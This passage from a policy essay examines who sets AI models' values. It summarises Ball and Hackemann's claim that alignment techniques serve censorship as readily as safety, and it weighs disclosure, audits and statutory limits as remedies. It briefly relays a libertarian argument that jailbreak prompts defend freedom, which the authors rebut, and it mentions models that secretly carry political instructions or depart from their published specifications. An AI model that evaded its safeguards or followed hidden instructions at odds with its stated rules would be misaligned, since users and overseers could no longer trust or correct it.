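Whoever decides a model's values will use the same alignment methods, which Ball and Hackemann argue work equally well for good and bad purposes. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre, so research that makes safeguards harder to evade does the same for censorship.

A censor can filter the training text, which is the most expensive method and changes a model most deeply, or write system instructions, which cost almost nothing but change only its surface behavior. Written constitutions are especially convenient because a developer can edit the principles without collecting new ratings from people. This let a thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot, and it would let a propaganda ministry do the same just as easily.

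Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it. The first criterion is reasonably clear, but the second could cover a great many ordinary business decisions, depending on who counts as powerful.

Ball and Hackemann consider two opposite objections. One is that of a libertarian, who might want to stop alignment research because adults can decide what to read and nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous ideas. On this view, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards protect freedom, as tools for evading internet blocks do. Ball and Hackemann reply that poorly aligned chatbots have reportedly contributed to suicides, that criminals would benefit from models without safeguards, and that the danger grows as AI acts with less supervision.

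Other critics might call the warning exaggerated, because governments can already ban models and democracies have courts. Ball and Hackemann answer that laws depend on a state's willingness and ability to enforce them. The point about bans is also weaker than it sounds, because people notice when a service disappears but can't easily tell when a fluent answer leaves something out.

The argument gives a reason to judge any power over model values by how the least trustworthy future holder might use it. Purnell and Thierer made much the same prediction about the FTC's proposal. The argument does not show, and is not meant to show, that safety research does more harm than good.

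### Disclosure, audits and shared limits

Some designs leave the choice of values with developers and users but make it harder to change those values secretly. The simplest requires every large developer to publish a model specification, with a record of changes and the reasons for them. However, a model may not follow its published specification, and OpenAI admits that its own models do not yet fully do so. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes rules and holds consultations that do not constrain its conduct.

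Governments' requests should also be disclosed. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises to tell users of its consumer products, in each answer, when it has left something out for legal reasons. The notice will describe the kind of information removed and the reason, without revealing the information, and OpenAI will also mark anything it has added. Users could then tell a legal restriction from a gap in the model's knowledge. But the promise is voluntary, a government could forbid the notice, and a company that gives in to a private phone call from a government would have no law to cite in the notice.

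A legislature could close part of that gap by making officials publish their own requests. American agencies can already ask vendors what changes they made for any government except the federal one. A public register that included federal requests would be more useful to American voters, who are best placed to punish the federal government for abuse.

Independent auditors could check whether developers and officials are telling the truth. Ball and Hackemann want developers to show auditors their training policies and data, and want researchers to build tests that work without a company's cooperation. These tests would cover politics worldwide and measure authoritarian leanings as well as left-right ones. Since no test can certify general neutrality, an auditor would do better to check narrower claims, such as whether a model follows its published specification or has secret political instructions.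 Neither the developer nor the government should be able to choose the auditor alone.

The last design sets limits that neither side can waive. OpenAI already promises never to allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, including in systems it builds with governments. But a company can rewrite its own promises, and the American government's treatment of Anthropic shows what may happen to one that keeps them. A statute would last longer. It could forbid officials from ordering undisclosed changes to political answers, and forbid developers from making them, whether or not an official had asked.

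Users would also need somewhere to complain. Abiri recommends an impartial review with published deadlines and the power to correct the rule as well as the individual answer. WLBT's viewers needed the same thing in the 1960s, and they got it only because a court overruled the regulator. In a country where no court will do that, such a statute would not bind the government, and people would have to rely on foreign audits and models the state did not control.
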